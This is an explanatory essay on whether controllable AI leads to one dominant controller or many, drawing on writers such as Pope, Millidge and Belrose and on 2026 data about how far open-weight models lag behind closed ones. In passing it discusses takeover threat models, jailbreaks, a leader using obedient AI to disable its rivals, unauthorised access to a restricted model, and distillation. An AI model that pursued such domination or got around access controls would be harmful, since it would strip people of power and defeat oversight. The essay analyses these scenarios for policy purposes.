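# Will Easily Aligned AI Have Many Controllers or One? Competition, Diffusion and the Case for a Multipolar Outcome

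## What does it mean for AI to have many controllers rather than one?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned when it does what its controller intends. The controller may be a person, a company or a state. Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to align systems much more capable than today's, and much of the writing on AI risk concerns what happens if alignment fails. If it succeeds, every powerful AI system will do what some controller wants, so it matters how many controllers there are. Some people who expect alignment to be easy also expect many controllers, because they think rivals will keep catching up with whoever is ahead. Others think one company or government could get far enough ahead to override everyone else.

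This definition of alignment doesn't require the intentions to be good, so a system that faithfully helps a dictator find dissidents is aligned. Many authors use the word in a stricter sense, for systems whose values match humanity's. Their arguments need some adapting before they apply to the question of how many controllers AI will have.

### One, a few or very many

A world is multipolar if several controllers hold advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest. The alternative is a single controller able to override all other actors. Much of the literature calls this a "singleton", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory.

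Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world republic as well as a tyranny, and a moral code that everyone came to enforce on everyone else might also qualify. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to city-states to nation states and beyond. That prediction is about the very long run, and several powers could coexist for a long time first. The dispute about AI controllers is mostly about the years in which advanced AI arrives.

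AI could end up with a single controller if someone gained what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, opened the relevant chapter to an online reading group, whose members discussed whether the atomic bomb met this definition. One argued that the United States could have dominated the world had it bombed Soviet cities in the first year and then quickly built more weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle that disagreement, but being the only owner of a new weapon for several years, as the United States was until 1949, is not obviously a DSA. Grace added that even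 if the whole country could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found it hard.

Someone who predicts a "multipolar" AI future may have two superpowers in mind or ten million firms. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, describes a sliding scale from an "AI-oligopoly", in which a small number of AIs compete in a semi-stable balance, to a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many. He applies game theory to the oligopoly, where each player can watch every other, and economics and evolutionary theory to the diluted world. In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, Tom Tugendhat sees power concentrating in the United States and China. This barely meets the definition of multipolar above, and it would be little comfort to people in other countries.

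The number of controllers also depends on what one counts. Millidge counts AI systems, but a thousand AI agents that all obey one firm have one controller. Counting developers can mislead too, because five competing American companies would have one controller if Washington could direct them all. RAND, an American policy research organisation, distinguishes how centralised development is from the geopolitical outcome in its eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work). The controller at the top may also be smaller than a state or a company. Bostrom wanted humanity to avoid, among other outcomes, one in which a state, an elite group or an individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else.

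### Why the number matters more if alignment works

The number of would-be controllers matters more if AI can be aligned, because otherwise none of them is really in control. Millidge points out that wealth and ownership mean little under a singleton, because people own things only "at the whim of the Singleton", and everything depends on what its makers aligned it to. If they aligned it to one person, that person's character would shape the whole world.

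The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein devised a thought experiment about misaligned machines that also applies to the people who control aligned ones. In it, each new superintelligence has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If there is only one, there is a ninety per cent chance that it won't share them. If there are many, about ten per cent will be on humanity's side, and that minority may be able to bargain and form coalitions. If alignment is solved, the machines' values are no longer left to chance, but their owners' intentions still are, and much the same reasoning applies to the owners. With one controller, everything depends on that controller's intentions, whereas a group of twenty would probably include some decent controllers and some awful ones.

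More controllers may not always be better. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty" of lasting conflict between AI powers. Bostrom lists advantages of a good singleton, chiefly that it could prevent arms races. But he warns that if a singleton goes bad, there is no outside society left to overtake it or take in its refugees. Optimists about alignment sometimes conflate the question of how many controllers there will be with the question of how many there should be.

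### How developers build AI, and how rivals copy it

Developers train an AI model by having a computer adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, using huge amounts of data until the outputs are good. Running the finished model is called inference. Training is a large cost that comes before the model earns anything, whereas inference costs a little each time somebody uses the model. Both need compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips that mostly sit in data centres. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the "scaling laws" that many leaders of AI companies believe in, which hold that a model's performance improves at predictable rates as its size, data and computing power grow. If so, spending more on chips fairly reliably produces more capable models.

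A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A company that keeps its frontier model's weights secret can sell access and cut customers off. Some developers instead publish the weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines. In November 2025, Yoshua Bengio wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Capability can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer needs enough of the stronger model's answers, but not its weights or the research behind it.

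A fast follower is a developer that reproduces the leader's capabilities soon after the leader shows them. Its lag is the time it takes to reach a capability the leader already had, and the capability gap is how much more capable the leader is at a given moment. The gap can grow enormously while the lag stays constant. If capability on some index doubles every year, a follower six months behind faces a leader about 1.4 times as capable. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lag means a leader 64 times as capable. Reports that "China is six months behind" give only the lag, so readers can't infer the gap from them without knowing how fast capability is growing.

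### The argument that nobody pulls away

David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, gave a compact version of the optimists' case in August 2025. In the post, which Marginal Revolution reproduced under the title *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores and that companies kept leapfrogging each other, which "shouldn't be possible" if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off. The fuller argument, as people who expect many controllers tend to make it, goes like this:

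1. Followers catch up. Whatever the leader shows to be possible, rivals reproduce before long.
2. Rival models become interchangeable, so that sellers compete mainly on price. Economists call this commoditization.
3. Inference gets cheaper, so that a capability only a few could afford comes within reach of many.
4. Many states will insist on AI of their own and will support national champions, developers that spare them from depending on foreign systems.
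5. Therefore no company, state or person pulls away from the rest.

There is some support for each premise. On catching up, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had beaten frontier American systems on several benchmarks and ranked first on one coding leaderboard. Sacks, who had been pleased to see American firms neck and neck, called this "concerning". On interchangeability, Simon Willison (2026) quoted the policy writer Dean Ball as saying that developers recoup a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competition emerges and margins shrink. On national champions, Tugendhat says sovereignty requires a country to be able to design, train and operate foundational AI systems itself, and that access to somebody else's tools is not enough. Governments that accept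 this standard have a reason to pay for a domestic developer even when a foreign model is better and cheaper.

Sacks's evidence fits the list less neatly than it seems. He also observed that models were specialising, some in coding and others in mathematics or personality. Specialisation may well stop one model from winning everything, but it counts against the second premise because specialised products are not interchangeable. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also reported his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". A close race is also weaker evidence than he suggested. Millidge, who leans towards expecting many AI powers, notes that we should also expect such a race if the singleton view is right. The leapfrogging of 2025 shows that no one had pulled far ahead by then, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI systems do most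 of the work of improving AI.

The argument also has a gap, because its four premises are about the spread of capability and its conclusion is about power. The conclusion follows only if no leader can turn a temporary lead into lasting control before the followers catch up.

### Three replies

One reply is that anyone who copies a model still needs machines to run it. Two controllers with identical weights are very unequal if one can run ten million copies and the other ten thousand. If a few companies or states own most of the world's compute, they stay ahead even when rivals catch up in software, and cheaper inference lets them run even more copies.

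Another reply is that leads compound. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve their successors faster. The first developer to start this process may widen its capability lead even over a rival that falls no further behind in time. According to Millidge, this requires the leader's capability to double in much less time than its closest competitor needs to catch up to the leader's current level. A lead could also compound through revenue and investment, which is the idea behind the term "decisive economic advantage."

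The last reply accepts that followers stay close and says that a small lead may suffice anyway. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the first two AI systems as an attacker and a defender. One pole results if the time the leader needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the follower's lag plus the time the follower needs to prepare a defence:

attack time < lag + defence time

Short lags help the follower but do not guarantee its survival. If attacks take less time to prepare than defences, the leader wins in this model even when the lag is close to zero. The model assumes that the leader wants to disable its rivals as soon as it can, which with aligned AI depends on the controller.

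### Two questions that divide the cases

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government, sort these disagreements by asking three questions in their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026; republished by Kritik Bakış, 2026). They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or hit limits for a while, how easily rivals can copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The answers combine into eight possible worlds.

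The question about superintelligence matters here because of what they attach to it: if AI gets that far, "even a narrow lead could prove decisive". China's strategy affects who is in the contest and how hard they try. That leaves two questions about the contest itself, whether a narrow lead could be decisive and how easy it is to catch up. Sorted by these, their eight worlds look roughly like this:

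| | A narrow lead could prove decisive | A narrow lead is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| **Catching up is easy** | Superintelligence proliferates if China races; otherwise the United States gets a brief window alone at the top | No country monopolises AI for long, and rivals compete to spread their systems first |
| **Catching up is hard** | An arms race if China races; otherwise the United States stands alone | A grinding innovation race if China races; otherwise a comfortable American lead |

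The table counts states, as Sullivan and Feldman do, so a single American lead could still be divided among several companies. People who expect many controllers mostly picture the top right cell, while those who expect one often picture the bottom left. Much of their disagreement is about how hard it is to catch up.

The top left cell is a harder case for the optimists, because one controller can still emerge there even if all four of their premises hold. Sullivan and Feldman write that Washington could use its brief window to try to block others from reaching the frontier, or to strengthen its own and its allies' defences. They do not say how long the window would last or how long blocking everyone else would take.

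## Does easy alignment favour many controllers or one?

Two writers appear to give opposite answers to this question. In January 2026 Beren Millidge wrote that the conditions for a singleton seem "quite constraining" and that he leans towards a future with many AI powers, though he thought it foolhardy to predict this confidently. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that AI will centralise power, partly because it is so easy to control.

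Millidge's reasons for expecting many controllers have little to do with alignment. He points to close races, strong competition, the spread of AI through the economy, and his guess that AI systems will get diminishing returns from improving themselves. He leaves open how well alignment will go, so people who expect many controllers because alignment is easy can't use his argument as it stands. Pope does draw a conclusion about power from easy alignment, but they would not welcome it.

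### Why controllable AI could centralise power

Pope wrote his essay for an online debate about pausing AI development. He sorts methods of control into prompting, training and direct intervention in another mind's thinking, and claims that each gives developers far more control over AI than it gives anyone over people.

Pope uses "prompting" broadly to mean shaping what somebody perceives, so it covers threats, bribes and arguments as well as text typed into a chatbot. A developer controls all of an AI system's inputs and can try many versions of a prompt without the system having access to the others. Parents, schools and propagandists try to train people, but they control only a small part of what a person experiences. A developer chooses all the training data, decides which actions to reward, and can test the trained system in millions of situations. Pope's example of direct intervention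 on a human is getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable. Researchers routinely alter the internals of AI systems, which have no legal right to refuse.

Pope adds that research on controlling AI is much easier than research on controlling people. After an experiment, researchers can restore a model to exactly its earlier state and try something else. Spending $50 million to make one human perfectly obedient would be a terrible investment, but spending the same amount on a model would make every copy of it obedient. He therefore expects control over AI to improve much faster than control over people.

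Pope thinks this control will go mostly to those who can afford to build the largest models. He cites OpenAI, which began as a pure nonprofit and became a "capped profit" company to raise the money it needed. He expected a "relative handful" of large organisations to lead the development of the most powerful systems.

Finally, Pope thinks present societies depend on two limits: rulers can directly control only so much, and rich and poor people have roughly similar intelligence. Both limits weaken once governments, companies and wealthy individuals can convert money into "extremely loyal intelligence". He suspects that societies don't recover once they pass some level of centralisation. In his example, which doesn't require superintelligence, the government of an unfree country has AI read everyone's messages and decide whom to imprison. He thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was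 probably more than capable of the reading, and that collecting the messages was the harder part.

Controlling AI better than people gives a ruler more power only if AI can do the work those people did. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong essay that assumes AI obeys its operators, supplies this missing premise. Holding power used to require the cooperation of many humans, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could delay carrying them out. If AI takes over their jobs, they lose that leverage. Katja Grace doubted that a small group could have dominated the world with atomic bombs, but such a group would have fewer people to persuade if it had an AI army and civil service.

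Pope's argument also depends on who controls the model. He denies that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, show that AI is hard to control. In his view, a model typically obeys the most recently applied control technique, so different people control it at different times. Sam Marks disagreed in a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Marks argued that if a developer wants a model never to say racist things and a user easily gets it to, the developer has failed at alignment, even though the user has succeeded.

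If Pope is right about this, controllability favours central control less than he suggests. A model that obeys whoever last worked on it will also obey a thief who steals its weights, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it. The original developer benefits from an obedient model only while it can stop others from controlling that model.

### What slows centralisation down

One of the points Pope concedes to the other side comes from the economics writer Noah Smith, who observed that running a model costs far less than training it. Once a model has learned a skill, many people can use that skill cheaply, so powerful organisations would gain less from hoarding skilled staff. Pope called this an extremely good point and expected it to be one of the most significant brakes on centralisation. But it would only slow centralisation, and a model's owner can decide to end cheap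 access.

He was less convinced by the idea that small, specialised models will beat big central ones. He thought such models would amount to ordinary software, which has a mixed record on centralisation but, in his view, tends slightly towards it.

Regulation could increase or reduce centralisation. Pope thought a pause that bound all the leading developers equally would very likely reduce it, because others could catch up, whereas a pause that bound only half of them would let the rest pull further ahead. He also suggested that AI regulation might reduce centralisation on average, since countries that are behind in AI will probably regulate it less strictly.

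### What other optimists have said about power

Pope's best-known statement of optimism is "AI is easy to control", which he wrote with Nora Belrose in 2023. Byrnes reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at one per cent, and that most of the essay is about whether controlling AI has an easy technical solution. In a later exchange, Belrose explained that their one per cent excluded misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI on purpose. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI would count as misuse, so the estimate doesn't cover that outcome.

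In that exchange, Belrose weakly expected defence to have the advantage over attack, "mainly through centralization-of-power effects", so she seems to have counted on some centralisation to keep rogue AI in check. She also called the idea of a sudden runaway takeoff "pretty ludicrous". If she is right, a single controller won't emerge that way, but she wasn't forecasting how many controllers there will be.

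A few months earlier, Belrose (2023) had written more about concentrated power in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, warning that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny". She also objected that a pause makes a fast takeoff more likely, in which one or a handful of AIs suddenly become more capable and gain immense power. Pope thought a uniform pause would help followers catch up. They could both be right, if followers close in during the pause and someone leaps ahead after it. Still, Belrose and Pope agree that AI is easy to control, yet they expected a pause to affect the distribution of power in quite different ways.

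Another commenter on Byrnes's post, a member of the optimists' Discord group, first put the chance of doom below five per cent. A year later they gave a figure closer to twenty per cent that included outcomes such as stable totalitarianism, and said the earlier number had probably covered only extinction. When somebody then asked how to stop the first company with obedient, human-level AI from dominating everyone else, the commenter was "very uncertain" and felt out of their depth. This is only one person, but the exchange shows that someone can be confident about alignment and still have little idea what happens to power afterwards.

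More recent writing doesn't settle the matter either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades and control to stay mostly with "people and organizations". Their prediction could hold whether three organisations were dominant or three million were. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay associated with the Foresight Institute, a funder of decentralised AI projects, argues that people should take multipolar futures more seriously, but its stated aim is not to persuade readers that such futures are more likely.

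Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, worries in *All Watched Over* (2026) that concentration of power could be the "default path". He compares AI with the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which were large, expensive and unpopular with the political left. Californian hobbyists hoped for small, cheap computers, and their movement led to the personal computer. Barak points out that AI is instead moving into ever larger data centres. He thinks people can still choose a different outcome through laws and institutions, and that nobody, not even an aligned AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. This is a view about what people should do, and it doesn't depend on alignment being easy.

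### How easy alignment helps followers, and leaders

Easy alignment plausibly keeps more developers in the contest. Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra effort needed to make a system aligned as well as capable. If the tax is high, a careful developer falls behind careless ones. Millidge describes a sharp trade-off between safety and speed in a race to build a singleton, and he traces it to the assumption that alignment takes extra effort. If that effort is small, a careful follower can stay close to the leader without neglecting safety.

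Easy alignment saves leaders the same money and time, though. Suppose that if alignment were hard, the leading developer would have to stop for six months to make its next system safe, and followers could then copy its solution. The leader would lose up to six months of its lead, a loss it avoids if alignment is easy. A low alignment tax helps careful developers compete with careless ones, but it isn't obvious that it helps followers compete with leaders.

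The case also relies on developers correcting mistakes in later systems. Millidge doubts that alignment researchers in 2015 could have aligned GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors. Developers learned from several years of earlier models and found methods that worked reasonably well. He argues that a flawed first system matters less when there are many AI powers, because better systems soon supersede it. This is a good reason to think that a multipolar world makes alignment easier, but it isn't a reason to think that easy alignment makes the world multipolar.

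Coming second is also more tolerable in Millidge's multipolar world. A developer that arrives months or even years late loses some market share, but its rival never gains enough of an advantage to destroy it. Developers who believe this have less reason to race recklessly. But the argument assumes that no leader gets a decisive strategic advantage, so it can't also be evidence that none will. Easy alignment might even make winning more tempting, because a government that trusted its AI completely would have one less reason not to use it to attack every rival at once.

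### What a loyal workforce does to the size of organisations

Organisations usually stop gaining from growth eventually. Departments pursue their own interests, instructions get garbled on the way down, and managers spend more time watching each other. These problems have helped keep any one company or empire from absorbing the rest, but Millidge concedes that AI systems might mostly avoid them.

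Millidge hopes that AI systems would be free of internal disloyalty and so would not need to police it. They could also communicate much faster. By his rough figures, people exchange about one word per second, while AI systems might pass their internal states to each other at terabytes per second. An organisation made of such systems could keep benefiting from scale for much longer than a human one. He calls all of this highly speculative and offers no measurements of how large such an organisation could get.

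Millidge illustrates the point with strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a bigger empire produces more science and more soldiers and so grows bigger still. Designers add penalties for expansion to keep the leading player from getting too far ahead. He thinks that these penalties are unhistorical, and that designers need them because their games can't simulate officials and aristocrats who put their own interests first. A ruler with obedient AI would have far fewer such people to worry about.

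How much would this help the leader? Let S be an organisation's size, and suppose two rivals both grow according to the same rule:

growth per year = g × S^a

If a is below 1, the larger organisation grows by a smaller percentage each year, so its rival slowly catches up in relative terms. If a equals 1, both grow by the same percentage, and a leader twice the size of its rival stays twice the size. The leader pulls away in relative terms only if a is above 1. Removing disloyalty and coordination costs raises a. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 would hurt followers, who would no longer catch up just because the leader had become unwieldy, but it wouldn't make the leader's relative advantage grow.

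Millidge also suggests that internal disorder was the main obstacle to world domination until about the 17th and 18th centuries. By then, European states could run huge empires with few serious revolts, and their main constraint was other European powers. If he is right, making states more loyal internally would remove an obstacle that was no longer the main one.

Obedient AI could matter more inside a state. A president who wants to rule without parliament needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and obedient AI could replace many of them. So the clearest effect of a loyal AI workforce may be to shrink the group that controls each power, perhaps to one person, without reducing the number of powers. But the AI's loyalty doesn't determine who gives the orders. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that putting ultimate power in one organisation encourages intense competition for the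 top position, which often favours ruthless people. Obedient AI would make that position more valuable, and people would still compete for it.

### Safety measures can push either way

Millidge points out that many safety measures against misaligned AI also push towards a multipolar world, which he thinks may be more dangerous than a singleton. Good computer security, for example, makes it harder for a rogue system to sabotage anyone, but also harder for an aligned system to disable its misaligned rivals. Someone who expects a singleton to be bad should welcome this effect, and Millidge says they should even welcome a close race, because it leaves the winner less time to take over.

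This paradox supports the multipolar case only if people build the defences. If alignment is easy, they have less reason to fear rogue AI and might build fewer defences. They would still have reason to build some, to protect themselves from criminals and foreign governments with obedient AI.

Other safety measures reduce the number of controllers. Byrnes argues that even if alignment had an easy technical solution, some people would build AI with dangerous goals of its own, to make money, to win a war or just to see what happens. He expects a future with both supervised and out-of-control AI. Governments that agreed with him might allow very few organisations to build powerful systems. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak objects to measures that reduce competition among AI providers or restrict advanced AI to "the blessed few", and prefers narrow rules aimed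 at specific, measurable risks. Easy alignment weakens one argument for restricting access, that most developers will fail to control what they build, but leaves the concern that they will control it and use it badly.

### Fewer disagreements than it seems

Pope's and Millidge's forecasts are more compatible than they sound. Pope expects a handful of large organisations to lead. Millidge thinks that if nobody gains a decisive advantage, the likely medium-term result is a "somewhat stable AGI oligopoly". A world of twelve governments, each with a perfectly loyal AI police force and none able to overrule the others, would fit both forecasts. They sound different because Pope is mostly worried about the gap between powerful organisations and everyone else, while Millidge is asking about the gap between the AI powers themselves.

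Easy alignment probably widens the gap that worries Pope, since it lets the people at the top do without the cooperation of those below. Its effect on the gap between AI powers is much less clear, because they all get obedient AI. Easy alignment by itself doesn't favour one controller or many. A lot depends on whether rivals get similarly capable systems at about the same time and can run similar numbers of them.

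## How quickly do followers catch up with the leading developer?

In early December 2026, the best AI model that anyone could download was about as good as the best one on sale three months earlier. Estimates of this lag from that year range from two to ten months, depending on the test and the counting method. Most compare closed American models with open-weight models, many of them Chinese, because outsiders can test both. These comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress towards the frontier one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

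### How capabilities spread

Followers have an easier job than leaders because they know what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts as the first reasoning models, meaning models that work through a problem in a long chain of steps before they answer. OpenAI hid the full chain from users and kept the details of its training method secret, but the release showed other developers that such models could be built. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 at 130 days behind the frontier at launch, which is the number of days since OpenAI had released o1-preview and o1-mini.

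DeepSeek then published a description of how it had trained R1, so other developers could learn from it. Leading companies publish less about their best models than they used to, but employees still take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which is now one of OpenAI's main rivals. People who change employer also know which experiments failed, which papers rarely report.

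*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning, and "agentic" models that carry out long tasks with tools) and describes the same cycle in each. One company jumped ahead at the start, then others identified the key advances, reverse-engineered them and closed the gap. The time open models took to catch up with the era's first closed model halved with each era. Three eras are a small sample, though, and the leader has usually advanced further by the time anyone matches the model that opened the era.

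Distillation is a more direct route, because the follower needs only the stronger model's answers. Stealing the weights would be faster still and could cut the lag to almost nothing. Lesser breaches have happened. In April 2026, AI Central's *A week of new models* reported that a small private group had used a contractor's credentials to access Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about forty partners. The group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. This kind of access does not include the weights, but it is enough for distillation.

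### Counting the days

Raschka measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. He uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. No open-weight model had surpassed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, when Raschka made his comparison, so the open-weight frontier was then 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

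The figures of 64 and 93 days are both correct, and they describe the same model. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better, and then it drops. Suppose a follower releases a model every 100 days, and each is 64 days behind at launch. On average it is

64 + 100/2 = 114 days behind.

The launch figure makes followers look closer to the leader than other measures do. Raschka's figures for earlier launches show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

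The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Using this index, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. It also compared Chinese and American models, including both open and closed ones, and found that the Chinese lag ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and late 2025.

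Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) relies on data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task an AI system can complete half the time. It expresses length as the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so its estimated lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling:

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage about seven hours. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with the length of task they can manage doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months and then pull ahead. I would not extrapolate these rates very far, because developers can't get ahead by copying alone. Mozilla also has a stake in the result, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just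 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. Still, Mozilla's figure is close to Epoch's.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well models can attack computer systems. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June 2026, performed like a closed model from February 2026 on short cyber tasks and like one from November 2025 on longer ones.

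In November 2026, reports said the lag was growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it could reach nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers had made distillation harder. The article also said that Epoch had put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in "intelligence". This figure probably comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier on an index of cyber capability, not general intelligence.

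| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, general index | 64 days at launch, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | Best US open-weight model, same index | 177 days on 3 December |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models, ECI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese against US models, ECI, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
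| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, if distillation gets harder | Up to 9 months |

The nine-month figure is a forecast by Tom's Hardware, which assumes that new obstacles to distillation will slow Chinese developers further. Raschka's comparison, made shortly afterwards, shows no such slowdown yet. But Moonshot must have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro mostly before the obstacles appeared, so the comparison could hardly have shown their effect.

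### Why the estimates disagree

How close a follower appears to be to the leader depends on the test. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that GLM-5.2 came within one point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of engineering projects that take hours. On SWE-Marathon, which sets longer jobs such as building a compiler, it scored half as high as Opus. Both results are about programming.

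Public benchmarks may also understate how far followers lag, because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions stay secret. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, which reports his analysis, adds that a US government study found a similar gap. He thinks the Chinese labs may be tuning their models to the public tests without meaning to. American labs tune to benchmarks too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes mild tuning as standard across the industry and says many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. This somewhat inflates everyone's public scores, but Tveit Ihle's result suggests that followers' scores are inflated more, in which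 case the estimates of about four months are too low. His analysis predates GLM-5.2, so it may not describe the newest models.

Developers also choose which results to publish. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. British and American government testers were less impressed. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

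Cyber results vary, though. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in AISI's tests, the four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks and the seven-month figure from attacks on simulated networks, one of them with 32 steps. AISI gives the second figure less weight because it used few scenarios, and because a model might fail them through poor planning rather than poor hacking. It also found that the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since shrunk. the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that in tests by the company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks on simulated corporate networks, against 81 per cent for a cyber model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. The eight-point gap is not wide, but the models were following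 instructions, which is easier than devising an attack.

The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in time or in score. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight ECI points along with the four-month lag. But the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right because the frontier rises in jumps.

Measuring a follower's lag from the first model that passed its score tends to make the lag look shorter than measuring the gap in points. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which seems to have been the first closed model above that level, had come out five months earlier and scored 153.5. The first method treats Kimi as level with Gemini, and so five months behind, even though it scored two points lower. Three days after Kimi's release,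 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. Kimi was then almost eight points behind, which is between six and seven months at the usual rate of progress.

These scores are also quite uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, a spread equal to about nine months of progress at the frontier. Some of the uncertainty probably affects all models alike, so comparisons between them may be more reliable than this range suggests. Still, a one-month difference between two estimates means very little.

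Raschka's scores raise the same issue. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are 14 points apart, or about three months by his measure. Kimi is also about three months behind the frontier, but it is 31 points below the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2. The followers may be staying the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability. Alternatively, Fable 5.2 may just have been an unusually large jump.

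Some widely quoted scores are even harder to compare over time, because the tests behind them changed. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is separate from the Progress Index that Raschka uses, Z.ai's best model was three points behind Claude Opus 5 in August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In November the best Chinese model scored 47 and Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between and added some on which Chinese models did worse, as Tom's Hardware acknowledges, so these figures don't show that the gap grew by 15 points.

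Finally, most of these estimates track the best open-weight model, whoever made it, so they measure how far behind the nearest follower is. The typical follower is further behind. Amazon's model was about three months behind Moonshot's, even though Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world. One close follower shows that there are at least two serious contenders, but not that there are many.

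### How often the lead changes hands

The gaps between closed developers are smaller. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasts about seven weeks.

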